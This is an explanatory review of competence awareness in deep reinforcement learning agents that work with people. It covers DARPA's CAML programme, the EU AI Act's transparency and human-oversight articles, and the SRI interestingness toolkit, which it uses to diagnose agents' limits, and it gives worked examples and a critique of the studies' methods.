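# Competence awareness in deep reinforcement learning agents that work with people in healthcare, manufacturing and transportation

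## What is competence awareness, and why does shared work need it?

Competence awareness is the ability of an artificial agent, alone or through attached tools, to assess how well it can do a given task under given conditions and to report the result to the people who work with it. The term does not imply consciousness. The ability matters most for agents that learn by trial and error instead of following rules an engineer wrote, because even their makers cannot easily foresee what they will do in a new situation. Researchers have proposed such agents for treatment advice, factory scheduling, driving and traffic control. These agents output an action in any situation, and they do not signal that a situation is beyond their competence unless someone has built in a way to do so.

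Suppose a robot that carries supplies between hospital wards has been trained on both normal and slippery floors. On a normal floor it takes the shortest path, which runs past the top of a staircase. On a slippery floor it sensibly keeps well away from the stairs. A nurse who has worked with the robot only on dry days expects the short path, so one morning, after the floor has been cleaned, she parks a bed in the corridor that the robot now needs. To her the robot looks broken. A colleague who had seen it only on wet floors would find the short path alarming. Neither knows that the state of the floor is a competence-controlling condition, a feature of the situation that changes how the agent behaves or how well it does.

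### How the agent learns

The robot learns its behaviour through reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent observes a state (where it is, what stands nearby, perhaps how much its wheels are slipping), selects an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Engineers choose the rewards, and the agent has to find behaviour that earns them. Its policy is the resulting rule that maps states to actions. A trace is the step-by-step record of one run.

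Researchers write the problem down as a Markov decision process, which Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, describe with four parts: the possible states, the possible actions, the rewards, and the probabilities of reaching each next state from the present state and action. The best policy is the one that maximises the value function, the total future reward the agent can expect from a state:

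V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E stands for the average over all possible random outcomes. The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For example, with γ at 0.9, a reward of 100 three steps away counts as 72.9.

If we ignore discounting, simple arithmetic explains the robot's two habits. Suppose each step earns a reward of −1, the short path takes 6 steps and the wide one 10, and a fall down the stairs earns −100. On a dry floor the robot never falls, so the short path is better, with a total reward of −6 against −10. If a slippery floor brings a 10% chance of a fall on the short path, that path's expected reward drops to about −16 and the wide path is better. The two paths are equal when the chance of falling is 4%. Nobody wrote that threshold down, and the trained agent doesn't store it in any form that a nurse or an engineer could look up.

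Real problems are far too large for such calculations. *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2020) uses a deliberately simple game in which an agent on an 8 × 8 grid collects three fuel pods and heads for a goal while an adversary chases it. Even this game has about nine billion possible starting layouts if no two things share a square. Exact methods have to go through every combination of state and action, so designers use approximations instead. Deep reinforcement learning makes the approximation with a neural network of many layers, which takes in a state and outputs an action, a value or both. The network also produces an output for states unlike any in its training, and the output alone doesn't show that it is a guess.

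Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts what will happen after an action. The one that Acharya and colleagues trained takes the positions of the agent and its adversary, plus a proposed action, and returns probabilities for where both will be one step later. Engineers can sample the next positions from those probabilities, feed them back in and repeat until the agent reaches the goal, loses to the adversary or runs out of time. This produces an imagined trace without wear on a real robot, though the trace can only be as accurate as the model.

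### What an average score leaves out

Developers commonly summarize an agent's performance in one number, its average reward or its success rate over a set of test runs. Suppose two delivery robots both complete 94% of their runs. One succeeds 94% of the time on any floor. The other succeeds 99% of the time on dry floors and 50% on wet ones, and one test run in ten had a wet floor (0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 50 = 94.1). If the staff knew this, the second robot would be more useful to them than the first, because they could send it out when floors were dry and carry things themselves when floors were wet. If they know only the average, they will send it out on wet floors too, and half of those deliveries will fail. The second robot's average also depends on how often the test floors were wet, so 94% would overstate its success rate on a ward where cleaners mop every hour.

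A success rate doesn't show changes in behaviour that leave the result the same. The robot that takes a wide path around the stairs still arrives just as reliably, so the nurse could not have predicted the detour from how often it arrives.

The tools researchers build to describe agents have the same problem. Acharya and colleagues trained a decision tree, a chain of readable yes-or-no questions, to predict from the starting layout whether their agent would succeed. It was right on 86.9% of real test runs. But its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, was only 65.9%. Always giving the same answer would score 50%. The tree was evidently much less accurate on one of the two outcomes, most likely the rarer one. If failures are rarer, the tree is probably weaker at predicting the outcome a partner most needs to foresee.

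### Competence against a standard

Whether an agent is competent depends on the task, the setting and who is judging. Israelsen and colleagues accordingly define competence (they write "competency", as many in the field do) as the skills and behaviours that an evaluator expects of an agent if it is to carry out tasks to a desired standard.

Their running example is an autonomous truck that must deliver doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. Ground sensors give imperfect reports of the gang's location. They use "agent" to mean only the software (its algorithms, models and data). Roads, weather, hardware and processor temperature belong to the context. The outcomes are whatever the evaluator cares about, such as delivery time, interceptions or crushed doughnuts. The standard is a benchmark for those outcomes, such as a minimum rate of successful deliveries.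 The evaluator might be the dispatcher, the bakery's owner or a city official. It might also be software, including the agent itself, but a person still has to supply the standard.

Swapping the doughnuts for bread or medical supplies doesn't change the truck's competence. Telling it to save fuel or avoid potholes may make it incompetent if the designers never planned for that, even though its code hasn't changed. A tighter deadline can have the same effect. Because people choose the standards, a vendor and a hospital can assess one agent honestly and disagree. A useful statement of competence is therefore narrow. Israelsen and colleagues offer a model statement that covers evading the gang over 80 km with a 200 kg load at no more than 50 km/h, with the ground sensors between 0 and 30 °C, so it doesn't apply at 35 °C.

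Designers could instead list every assumption they made and have the software check each one during operation. Israelsen and colleagues doubt that this would scale to sophisticated agents, which rest on a huge number of assumptions. Designers cannot know beforehand which ones will matter, and the checks could take more computation than the decisions. A broken assumption also need not lead to failure, since the gang's motorcycles may break down as well. The researchers instead compute indicators from quantities that the decision-making process already produces. One of these indicators, outcome assessment, compares predicted results with the standard. This avoids having to list every assumption, but flaws in the agent's model of the world also affect the indicators, and the researchers concede that it is hard to tell whether any given assessment is correct.

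The use of an assessment depends on when it is made. Before the run, it can help the dispatcher decide whether to send the truck. During the run, a road closure may require a new assessment. Afterwards, an assessment can show whether the software or hardware needs an upgrade. An assessment made before the run has to rely on prediction, while a later one can use what happened but may come too late to help that delivery. Predictions of success also need to be checked against results, which researchers call checking calibration. If an agent gives each of a set of tasks an 80% chance of success, about 80% of them should succeed.

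### Chance and inexperience

An agent can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, and more training does not remove it. In the grid game, the adversary moves partly at random, so even an agent with unlimited practice could not predict its moves with certainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of experience, and more data can reduce it. A robot that has never encountered a wet floor has this kind of uncertainty, even if wet floors behave predictably.

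One common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several models on the same problem and see where their predictions differ. Acharya and colleagues used such an ensemble for their world model. Whether uncertainty is epistemic or random depends on what the robot can sense. A skid seems random to a robot that cannot sense moisture, but the robot could learn to predict the same skid if it had a moisture sensor.

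People need to know whether the problem is chance or the agent's inexperience because the remedies differ. They can allow for chance by leaving a margin, such as a spare bed's width in the corridor. If the agent is inexperienced, they can train it further or keep it away from the unfamiliar case until they have.

DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), an announcement by the research agency of the US Department of Defense, illustrates how a report might include both sorts of information. A rider has to choose between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One distinguishes people from objects with 90% accuracy and has done so in those conditions more than 1,000 times. The other is 99% accurate but has done the task fewer than 100 times. The agency leaves the choice to the rider. If each time counts as one judgement, ordinary sampling error puts the first car's accuracy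 somewhere between 88% and 92% and the second's between roughly 94% and nearly 100%, so the second still appears more accurate. The case for the first car therefore depends on whether its thousand runs covered heavier rain and darker streets than the other car's hundred, which the counts do not show.

### Appropriate trust

Better information about an agent is useful only if it changes how people rely on it. In their 2004 review of trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See argued that designers should aim for trust that matches what the automation can do, not simply for more trust. Appropriate trust means relying on an agent where it is competent and not elsewhere. A nurse who lets the robot go onto a wet floor it cannot handle is over-relying on it, while one who carries everything by hand after seeing it fail once in the wet is under-relying on it. The engineering literature often calls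 these misuse and disuse, and Israelsen and colleagues trace both to a system's failure to show people where its competence ends.

People's trust in a robot needs to vary with its capability, as well as being right on average. Suppose the staff treat the robot that succeeds 99% of the time in the dry and 50% in the wet as 94% reliable everywhere. Their trust is correct on average, but slightly too low on dry days and far too high on wet ones. They lack what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability.

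People judge one another's competence fairly well. In a 2023 interview quoted by Israelsen and colleagues, the roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that we see a person do one thing and quickly judge what else they can do, but that generalising from performance to competence in this way fails for AI. Human abilities tend to go together. A porter who steers a loaded trolley through a crowded corridor can be expected to notice a wet floor and slow down. A trained agent's abilities depend on its training conditions and rewards, which may or may not have produced both skills. An impressive run or an absurd failure is therefore weak evidence of how the agent will do in the next situation, which is why people can point to single episodes to "prove" that such systems are brilliant or useless.

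The wrong inference becomes part of the person's mental model, their understanding of what the agent will do and where it will fail. In aviation, a failure of this model is called automation surprise, in which a pilot gives a command and the aircraft changes state in a way the pilot did not expect. The desirable opposite is a shared mental model, which Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) describe in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a survey of research on teams of people and machines, as a common understanding of the task and of what each member does. They expect it to reduce miscommunication and raise trust. More trust is good only where the agent is reliable, and a nurse who understands the robot properly should trust it less in wet conditions. It is also uncertain how much of this holds on a real ward, because an earlier review of 76 studies, discussed by Chen and colleagues, found that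 most of the work took place in laboratories.

An explanation of an agent's decisions is not enough by itself for a person to judge whether the agent can do its job. The nurse may learn why the robot turned left and still not know whether she should have sent it. Israelsen and colleagues observe that methods for explaining decisions usually assume the agent is capable of its job.

### DARPA's programme

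On 31 January 2019, DARPA announced its Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme, the best-known attempt to make competence awareness a research field of its own. Jiangying Zhou, the programme manager, said the autonomous systems of the day could not indicate when to let a machine do its job, when to supervise it, or which machine or combination of machines to pick for a task. These systems' competence varied with the weather and lighting, but they gave their human partners no feedback about the changes.

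The formal call for proposals came out in February. Military & Aerospace Electronics (2019) summed up its aim as a system that can assess its own competence and strategy at a task and express both in a form people understand. DARPA's *CAML*, the programme's page, names four things such a system should have knowledge of:

- the abilities it has learned
- the conditions under which it learned them
- the strategies that resulted
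- the situations in which those strategies apply

The list includes much more than a confidence score. A robot could give accurate odds of success and still leave the nurse unprepared for the wide path, because the odds don't describe its strategy. The solicitation, reposted as DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, divided the research accordingly into four strands. The first was to give learning systems a memory of the conditions they meet. The second was to reduce behaviour to general patterns and find what controls them. The agency's example was a self-driving car with the rule "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly." The third was to combine both into statements of competence, and the fourth was to demonstrate the result on military platforms. The agency argued that users had to rely on conventional testing to predict what a machine could do, and that this had become increasingly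 unrealistic because of the complexity of learning systems and their surroundings.

DARPA intended commanders to use knowledge of a machine's competence to choose the right machine for a mission, decide how much autonomy to give it, and have its behaviour adapt to operating conditions. Hospitals and factories face the same decisions, but a nurse with only one robot cannot choose among machines and has less time to decide than a military planner.

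In September and October 2019 the agency awarded four contracts, worth about $21 million in total, to SRI International, Raytheon BBN Technologies, Teledyne Scientific & Imaging and BAE Systems. The plan allowed three years for research and one for demonstrations. By March 2023 Lael Rudd was the project lead, according to DOT&E's *CAML* (2023), a listing by the Pentagon's office for operational testing. DARPA now marks the programme as complete. These documents show what a large funder wanted and believed to be missing, but only experiments with people can provide evidence that a competence-aware agent makes a team work better.

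### What European law requires

The European Union has since written a related demand into law. Its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places duties on the providers of systems that it classes as high-risk, partly for the benefit of deployers, the organisations that use them. The European Commission's *Article 13*, which gives the text in force since July 2026, requires these systems to come with instructions that describe their capabilities and the limits of their performance. Providers must state the system's intended purpose, the level of accuracy they tested and expect, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy or lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must also report performance for particular groups of people. An average score would not meet these requirements, and the clause on circumstances comes close to requiring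 a list of competence-controlling conditions.

Article 14 deals with the people who oversee the system. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, providers must supply it in such a way that overseers can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the law calls automation bias
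- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override what it produces
- intervene, or stop it safely

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists awareness of over-reliance and understanding of limits among the components of effective oversight. It also notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific rules on human involvement.

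Neither article requires a system to assess itself while it runs. A provider could meet much of Article 13 with a well-written document, which amounts to an assessment made before the task by somebody other than the agent. The document would help the nurse if it mentioned wet floors and she had read it, but she could not learn from it that the floor is wet now. Article 14 also addresses over-reliance but not the opposite error, in which an overseer ignores good advice.

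Providers do not have to comply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure according to the National Law Review. They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because product-safety law covers them, such as AI in medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

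Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to factory robots, because the same amendment moved machinery into a different part of the Act. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the EU's separate machinery regulation, and these are to apply by 2 August 2028.

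## What can be measured inside a trained agent, and what does it reveal?

A provider that has to list the circumstances affecting an agent's performance cannot identify them from a success rate, but can look for them inside the agent. At every step, a deep reinforcement learning agent's networks output numbers that nobody sees in normal use, such as the probability of each possible action and an estimate of future reward. If those numbers change when the hospital robot reaches a wet floor, someone who logs them could notice the change even though the robot still completes every delivery.

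*IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) describes a software toolkit that collects such numbers and converts them into seven scores, called dimensions of interestingness. "Interesting" here means anything that might lead a person to look further into what the agent has learned, such as a sudden loss of confidence. The toolkit works with neural networks, whereas the pair's earlier method, described in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and tested on people using clips from the video game Frogger, worked only for agents that keep their estimates in a table. Both researchers work at SRI International, one of the four contractors in DARPA's programme, and DARPA funded the toolkit research.

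### From a trained policy to scores

The toolkit starts with an agent that has finished training. Researchers run the agent many times, varying the starting conditions where the environment allows. At each step, the software records what an onlooker could see (the observation, the action and the reward) and the outputs of the agent's networks. From these data it computes scores for each step, which should lie between −1 and 1. Each run thus produces one sequence per score, and nobody has to label any step as good or bad.

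The available scores depend on the learning algorithm, because different algorithms learn different things:

| Kind of algorithm | What the agent learns | Scores this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | A probability for each action in a state | Confidence, and a substitute version of Riskiness |
| Value-based | The future reward to expect from a state, or from each action in it | Value, Goal Conduciveness, Incongruity, Riskiness |
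| Model-based | A world model that predicts the next state and reward | Familiarity, if there are several models; Stochasticity, if they output probabilities |
| Distributional | The possible future rewards of each action, with their probabilities | Stochasticity |

Many agents combine these approaches. An actor-critic agent, for example, learns both a policy and a value function, which is enough to compute five of the seven scores.

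### Scores based on expected reward

**Value** places the agent's current estimate of future reward within the range of estimates it has produced:

Value(t) = 2v(t) − 1

Here v(t) is the value function's estimate at step t, rescaled so that the lowest estimate in any trace becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A high v(t) means that the agent estimates it is near its goal.

**Goal Conduciveness** measures how fast that estimate is rising or falling:

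Goal Conduciveness(t) = sin(arctan(100 · dv/dt))

The software approximates the slope, dv/dt, from the last three steps. The factor of 100 amplifies small slopes, and the sine and arctangent keep the result between −1 and 1. The score is 0.71 if v rises by 0.01 per step and −0.98 if it falls by 0.05 per step. A sharp fall may point to an outside event that the operator did not expect.

**Incongruity** compares what happened with what the agent had expected one step earlier:

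Incongruity(t) = [r(t) + γV(s(t)) − V(s(t−1))] / reward range

Reinforcement learning researchers call the part in square brackets the temporal-difference error. Suppose the hospital robot is six steps from its destination and predicts a total reward of −6, ignoring discounting. It takes one step, receives −1 and now predicts −5, so the error is −1 − 5 + 6 = 0. If it instead finds a parked bed that makes the rest of the route nine steps long, the error is −1 − 9 + 6 = −4. The toolkit then divides the error by the range of rewards in the task. If the robot's rewards run from −1 for a step to −100 for a fall, the range is 99 and the error of −4 becomes about −0.04. One very large reward or penalty can therefore make the scores for ordinary surprises close to zero.

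### Scores based on the choice of action

**Confidence** measures how far the agent's probabilities favour some actions over others:

Confidence(t) = 1 − 2J, with J = −(1/log n) Σ p log p

In this formula, n is the number of actions and p is the probability of each one. J is an evenness index from ecology, where it measures how evenly animals or plants are divided among species. J equals 1 when all actions are equally likely and 0 when the agent always picks the same one.

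If an agent chooses among four actions with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, J is 0.68 and Confidence is about −0.36, even though the agent would pick the same action seven times in ten. With probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, Confidence is about 0.76. When the other three actions are equally likely, the favourite needs a probability of about 0.81 before Confidence rises above zero, so an agent with a score of zero can still strongly favour one action. For agents that choose a continuous quantity, such as a force, the toolkit replaces J with a different measure of spread.

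Sequeira and Gervasio designed **Riskiness** to mark situations where the wrong action would do a lot of damage. For a value-based agent, it is the difference between the expected reward of the best action and that of the worst. At the top of a wet staircase this difference is large, and in an empty corridor it is small. An agent that learns action probabilities directly has no such estimates for individual actions, so the toolkit uses the gap between the two most likely ones instead:

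Riskiness(t) = 2(p₁ − p₂) − 1

The first set of probabilities above gives 0.2 and the second gives 0.92. This substitute contains no information about consequences, so it measures something different from the original. An agent gets a high score when it strongly prefers one of two harmless routes and a low score when it is undecided at the top of the stairs. Sequeira and Gervasio expect the result to resemble Confidence, but they hope it will also help find situations in which one action is especially undesirable. The printed formula does not do this, because if three actions have a probability of 0.33 each and the fourth has 0.01, the top two are tied and Riskiness is at its minimum of −1.

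### Scores for chance and inexperience

**Stochasticity** estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the part that comes from chance in the environment. A distributional agent predicts a range of possible future rewards for each action. The toolkit measures the spread of each range with an index D and averages the result over the actions:

Stochasticity(t) = average of (1 − 4|D − 0.5|)

To compute D, the software orders the K possible rewards from lowest to highest and keeps a running total of their probabilities. It replaces any running total above 0.5 with one minus that total, sums the results, and multiplies the sum by 2/(K − 1). D is 0 if one reward is certain, about 0.5 if all are equally likely, and 1 if the best and worst rewards each have a 50% chance. The printed formula therefore gives the same score, −1, to a certain result and to a 50% chance of each extreme. A 25% chance of one extreme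 and a 75% chance of the other scores 1, the maximum. If the code follows the formula, an operator could miss some of the most serious gambles.

**Familiarity** estimates epistemic uncertainty, the part due to inexperience. It requires an ensemble of K world models, each trained on a different sample of the agent's experience:

Familiarity(t) = 1 − (2/K²) Σ d(i, j)

The distance d(i, j) measures how far apart the next states predicted by models i and j are, and the sum covers every ordered pair. If all the models agree, the score is 1. With three models, if two agree and the third is 0.6 from both, the score is 0.47. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy. If none of the models has data from a wet floor, they may all predict the same dry-floor step, and the unfamiliar wet floor will score 1.

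Sequeira and Gervasio restrict the calculations to data available up to the current step, so that the software can run them while the agent works. But they scale Value using the highest and lowest estimates from the whole set of traces. A live version would have to reuse the limits from testing, and Value estimates in an unusual situation could fall outside them.

### Decisiveness and competence

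The researchers tried the toolkit on three agents, using 1,000 traces from each. They deliberately trained the agents to less than optimal performance so that there would be weaknesses to find.

The first agent played Breakout, an Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. It trained for two million steps and averaged 110 points per trace, with a standard deviation of 143. It often destroyed most of the wall and then kept the ball bouncing in a loop that missed the remaining bricks. The next agent controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that moves forward by applying forces at three joints. It was much more consistent, with an average reward of 3,415 and a standard deviation of 105. The last agent commanded a small army in the strategy game StarCraft II and had to destroy an enemy command centre. It could gain tanks or Banshees by capturing other buildings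 on the way. Banshees are aircraft that fly over obstacles, and the centre's defenders cannot shoot them down. The agent destroyed the centre in 36% of runs, lost all its units in 25% and ran out of time in 39%.

Hopper was the best performer, yet its mean Confidence was −0.8. The combat agent had a higher mean Confidence, about 0, but failed in almost two-thirds of its runs, so decisiveness evidently does not always indicate competence.

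Hopper's low score has several likely causes. The exact force hardly matters during much of a hop. Sequeira and Gervasio found that Confidence for the foot joint rose to about 0.3 as the robot prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, where moving the foot has little effect. Hopper's learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, also rewards an agent for keeping its actions varied, which by itself would lower the score. Hopper's Confidence is also calculated with the formula for continuous actions, so it is not strictly comparable with the combat agent's. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest using Confidence, among other uses, to find good moments to request human guidance, but an alert based only on low values would go off on every hop.

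Value is also hard to compare between agents. Hopper's mean Value was above 0.5 and the other two agents' were below zero, which Sequeira and Gervasio attribute partly to Hopper's better performance. But the toolkit rescales each agent's estimates of future reward against that agent's own highest and lowest. If one agent's estimates run from 2 to 4 and average 3.6, its mean Value is 0.6. If another's run from 200 to 1,000 and average 400, its mean Value is −0.5, although its average estimate is over a hundred times higher. The estimates can also be wrong, so a slippery route gets a high Value if the agent overestimates the reward from taking it.

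All three agents had a mean Incongruity near zero, which the researchers attribute to the lack of randomness in the rewards. But the mean would also be near zero in a random task if the agent's estimates were accurate, because good and bad surprises would cancel out. Individual peaks are more useful because they can mark events an operator would want to know about. In the combat task, they occurred when the agent gained Banshees or the enemy received reinforcements.

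Only Hopper's algorithm supplied all seven scores. Hopper's Familiarity score was close to 1, as expected for a robot tested in the simulation where it trained. The experiment therefore does not show whether the score would fall in an unfamiliar environment.

### Grouping runs by their scores

These problems affect comparisons between agents more than comparisons between runs of one agent. Sequeira and Gervasio next examined whether the scores could reveal competence-controlling conditions by sorting an agent's runs into groups. For Breakout, a trace ends when the agent loses one of its five lives. They averaged each score over the trace, calculated the distance between every pair of traces and applied hierarchical clustering, which starts with every trace in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups. They then watched videos to interpret the result:

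| Cluster | Traces | Lives | Points in the trace | Steps | What the videos showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 451 | 3.53 ± 0.75 | 11.5 ± 13.5 | 248 ± 238 | Early in the game, with little progress |
| 1 | 226 | 3.72 ± 0.45 | 318.4 ± 28.8 | 2,879 ± 1,131 | Early in the game, with good progress |
| 2 | 70 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 359.0 ± 0.0 | 740 ± 0 | The ball gets above the wall and destroys it from there |
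| 3 | 190 | 0.33 ± 0.47 | 29.3 ± 15.2 | 332 ± 181 | Late in the game, with a few bricks that the agent fails to clear |
| 4 | 63 | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 37.0 ± 0.0 | 166 ± 0 | Few bricks left, and the agent misses a ball at the lower right |

The clusters correspond to recognisable stages of the game, and the researchers stress that the method found them without using points or lives. This is some evidence that the scores carry information about the task. However, the clusters differed mainly in Value and Stochasticity, and Value is an estimate of future points, so the method did use information about points to some extent.

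Sequeira and Gervasio also had to choose the number of clusters. They calculated the silhouette coefficient, which compares a trace's average distance to its own cluster, a, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, b, as (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. Higher values mean better-separated clusters. By this measure, 14 clusters was the best choice, but they presented five because that gave a better balance between the number of clusters and their sizes. Using five is reasonable for an illustration, but it does not establish that the agent has five kinds of behaviour. *Learning from the Test* (2026) applied hierarchical clustering, with three different cut-offs, to runs that began in situations known to trigger faults, and the number of clusters varied widely between tasks. It found three or four clusters at every cut-off in MountainCar, a simple task in which a weak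 car has to climb a hill, but hundreds in Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, even at the loosest cut-off.

A more serious concern is that clusters 2 and 4 show no variation. All 70 traces in cluster 2 scored 359 points in 740 steps, and all 63 in cluster 4 scored 37 points in 166 steps. These are almost certainly repeats of identical runs. Other clusters may contain repeats too. The figures for lives in cluster 3 fit about 127 traces with zero lives and 63 with one, and those in cluster 1 fit 163 traces with four lives and 63 with three. Since 63 recurs, the agent seems to have played one particular game 63 times, with successive lives of that game ending up in different clusters. If so, the 1,000 traces contain far fewer than 1,000 distinct runs. Almost any method would group identical runs together, because the distance between them is zero, but deliveries on a hospital ward would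 never repeat so exactly. The repeats may also be why the silhouette coefficient favoured so many clusters.

The combat task is a better test because its starting conditions varied at random. In *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022) clustered 1,000 combat traces using an earlier, five-score version of the toolkit. They preserved the order of events with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two sequences to align them before measuring the distance between them. The silhouette coefficient was highest for eight clusters, but one of these held a single trace, so they used the second-best solution, which had seven.

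The clusters fell into two broad groups, according to whether the agent started with Marines or Marauders, two types of infantry. The clustering used only the scores, so it found this competence-controlling condition without being given the starting units as input. Obtaining Banshees was another such condition. Mean Value was 0.04 and 0.00 in the two clusters where the agent obtained them, compared with −0.39 to −0.71 in the rest. In three clusters, the agent captured tanks that then mostly wandered about. Mean Confidence in these clusters was between −0.25 and −0.37, so here a low score did indicate something the agent had not learned to do.

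But a commander could not have reliably told success from failure by Confidence alone. Confidence was 0.36 in the main cluster where the agent used Banshees to destroy the command centre, and almost as high, at 0.31, in a cluster where the Marines either attacked an unprotected centre or died attacking another building.

Clustering whole traces also gives each run a single label, even when the agent's behaviour changes several times during the run. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead groups individual actions, so the label can change partway through a run. For the hospital robot, this might label the detour around the stairs separately from the rest of the delivery.

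People still have to work out what a cluster means. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) argue that explainable reinforcement learning has lacked a formal definition of behaviour as a pattern across many runs. They propose that the user define a measure, which can be any function that assigns a number to a policy. For example, a hospital could measure the share of deliveries that pass within a metre of the stairs. This works well when staff know what worries them, while clustering might find a pattern that nobody had thought to measure. Rachum and colleagues analyse how three existing explanation methods could use such measures, but they have not implemented a method that does so.

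### Tracing a score back to the situation

Once designers have found an unusual score, they need to know what in the situation accompanied it. Both SRI studies use SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. SHAP divides a model's prediction among its inputs, which researchers call features. It starts from the average prediction, reveals the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. Since the result depends on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders. The contribution of feature i is:

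φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other features, including the empty set. Here f(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known, |S| is the number of features in S, and n is the total number of features. The fraction with the factorials is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

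For example, suppose a model predicts the agent's Confidence in using aircraft, and its average prediction is 0.6. If we know only that the aircraft have turned away from their target, the prediction falls to 0.2. If we know only that ground troops are fighting, it falls to 0.4. If we know both, it falls to −0.2. The turn contributes −0.4 if it is revealed first and −0.6 if it is revealed second, so its SHAP value is the average, −0.5. The same calculation gives the ground fighting −0.3. The two values add up to −0.8, the full change from 0.6 to −0.2.

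The combat agent observes map layers of 192 × 144 cells, which would make poor explanations, so the researchers converted each step into 529 features, such as the size and health of each force, the distance to the enemy and the orders given to each type of unit. They trained a separate model to predict each of 13 scores from these features. The scores included Confidence and Riskiness for each of four unit types as well as on average. The models were collections of small decision trees, each added to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. Most predicted well, but the researchers excluded Goal Conduciveness and Incongruity from the analysis because their models predicted poorly, probably because these scores depend on several steps.

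The reported accuracy may overstate how well the models would do on entirely new games. The researchers randomly assigned 80% of the steps to training and the rest to testing. Since consecutive steps of a game are nearly identical, the test data would have contained close copies of the training data. The amount of data is also unclear, because the papers report about 1.3 million training steps, roughly ten times what 1,000 traces with the stated average length of 160 steps could supply.

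For Value, the most important features included the distance to the command centre, the health of both forces and whether the agent was attacking the centre. Value was higher when the agent's force was healthy, when the enemy was weak and when an attack on the centre was closer to its target. This is expected, because the designers had rewarded the agent for capturing the centre, preserving its force and destroying the enemy's. The result is mainly useful as a check that the agent's estimates respond to sensible factors.

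Analysing single moments is more informative. Sequeira and Gervasio picked out steps where a score was abnormally high or low and calculated SHAP values for each. In one trace, the agent's Confidence in using Banshees, normally high, dropped suddenly around step 85. The SHAP values and the replay both indicated that the aircraft had turned away from the command centre while the ground units were attacking enemy Marauders. They conclude that the aircraft, which usually attack the centre alone, had to help the ground troops, and they report similar patterns in other cases of very low Confidence. They suggest that an operator could tell the ground units to avoid combat once the agent has aircraft, or that designers could change the reward and retrain the agent.

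The diagnosis is plausible and the remedy is practical, but SHAP cannot confirm either. It explains the predictions of the decision trees, a separate model from the agent. It also identifies features that accompany low Confidence but may not cause it. If aircraft usually turn away when ground fighting breaks out, SHAP splits the credit between the two events. The researchers could test their explanation by replaying the scene without the ground fight and checking whether Confidence recovers. If the remedy works, keeping the ground units out of combat should raise the success rate above 36%.

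### Who can use the scores?

Neither SRI study tested whether the scores help anyone. The researchers acknowledge this and call their experiments a necessary first step towards finding out what can be learned from the scores. This order makes sense, since there would be little point in designing displays for uninformative scores. Sequeira and Gervasio also say that the current toolkit is for agent designers who are experts in reinforcement learning. Their claim that it enables better-informed decisions about training and intervention goes beyond the evidence, because nobody in the experiments had to make such a decision.

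Feit, Metzger and Pohl (2022) adapted the older, table-based version for a web application that adjusts itself to changing demand. In *Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems*, they found that its measure of certainty was of little use for value-based deep agents. The measure examined whether an agent chose various actions in the same state or nearly always the same one. After training, a value-based agent always picks the action with the highest value, so it would appear certain everywhere. The new toolkit uses probabilities instead of counting choices, but for an agent that learns values, such as the Breakout agent, Confidence still depends on how the software converts those values into probabilities.

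Feit and colleagues replaced the old measure with one based on how unequal the action values are. They also split the reward into parts, such as user satisfaction and server costs, each with its own learned values. Their software flags a decision when at least one part strongly favours a different action from the one the agent chose. The flag shows a developer what the agent traded away, and the developer can raise the threshold if there are too many flags. *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2024) later tested this tool with 73 software engineers, split into one group that had it and one that did not. The study measured how well each group answered questions about the agent's decisions and how confident they were. A similar trial of the SRI toolkit could have designers predict where an agent will fail, with and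 without the scores.

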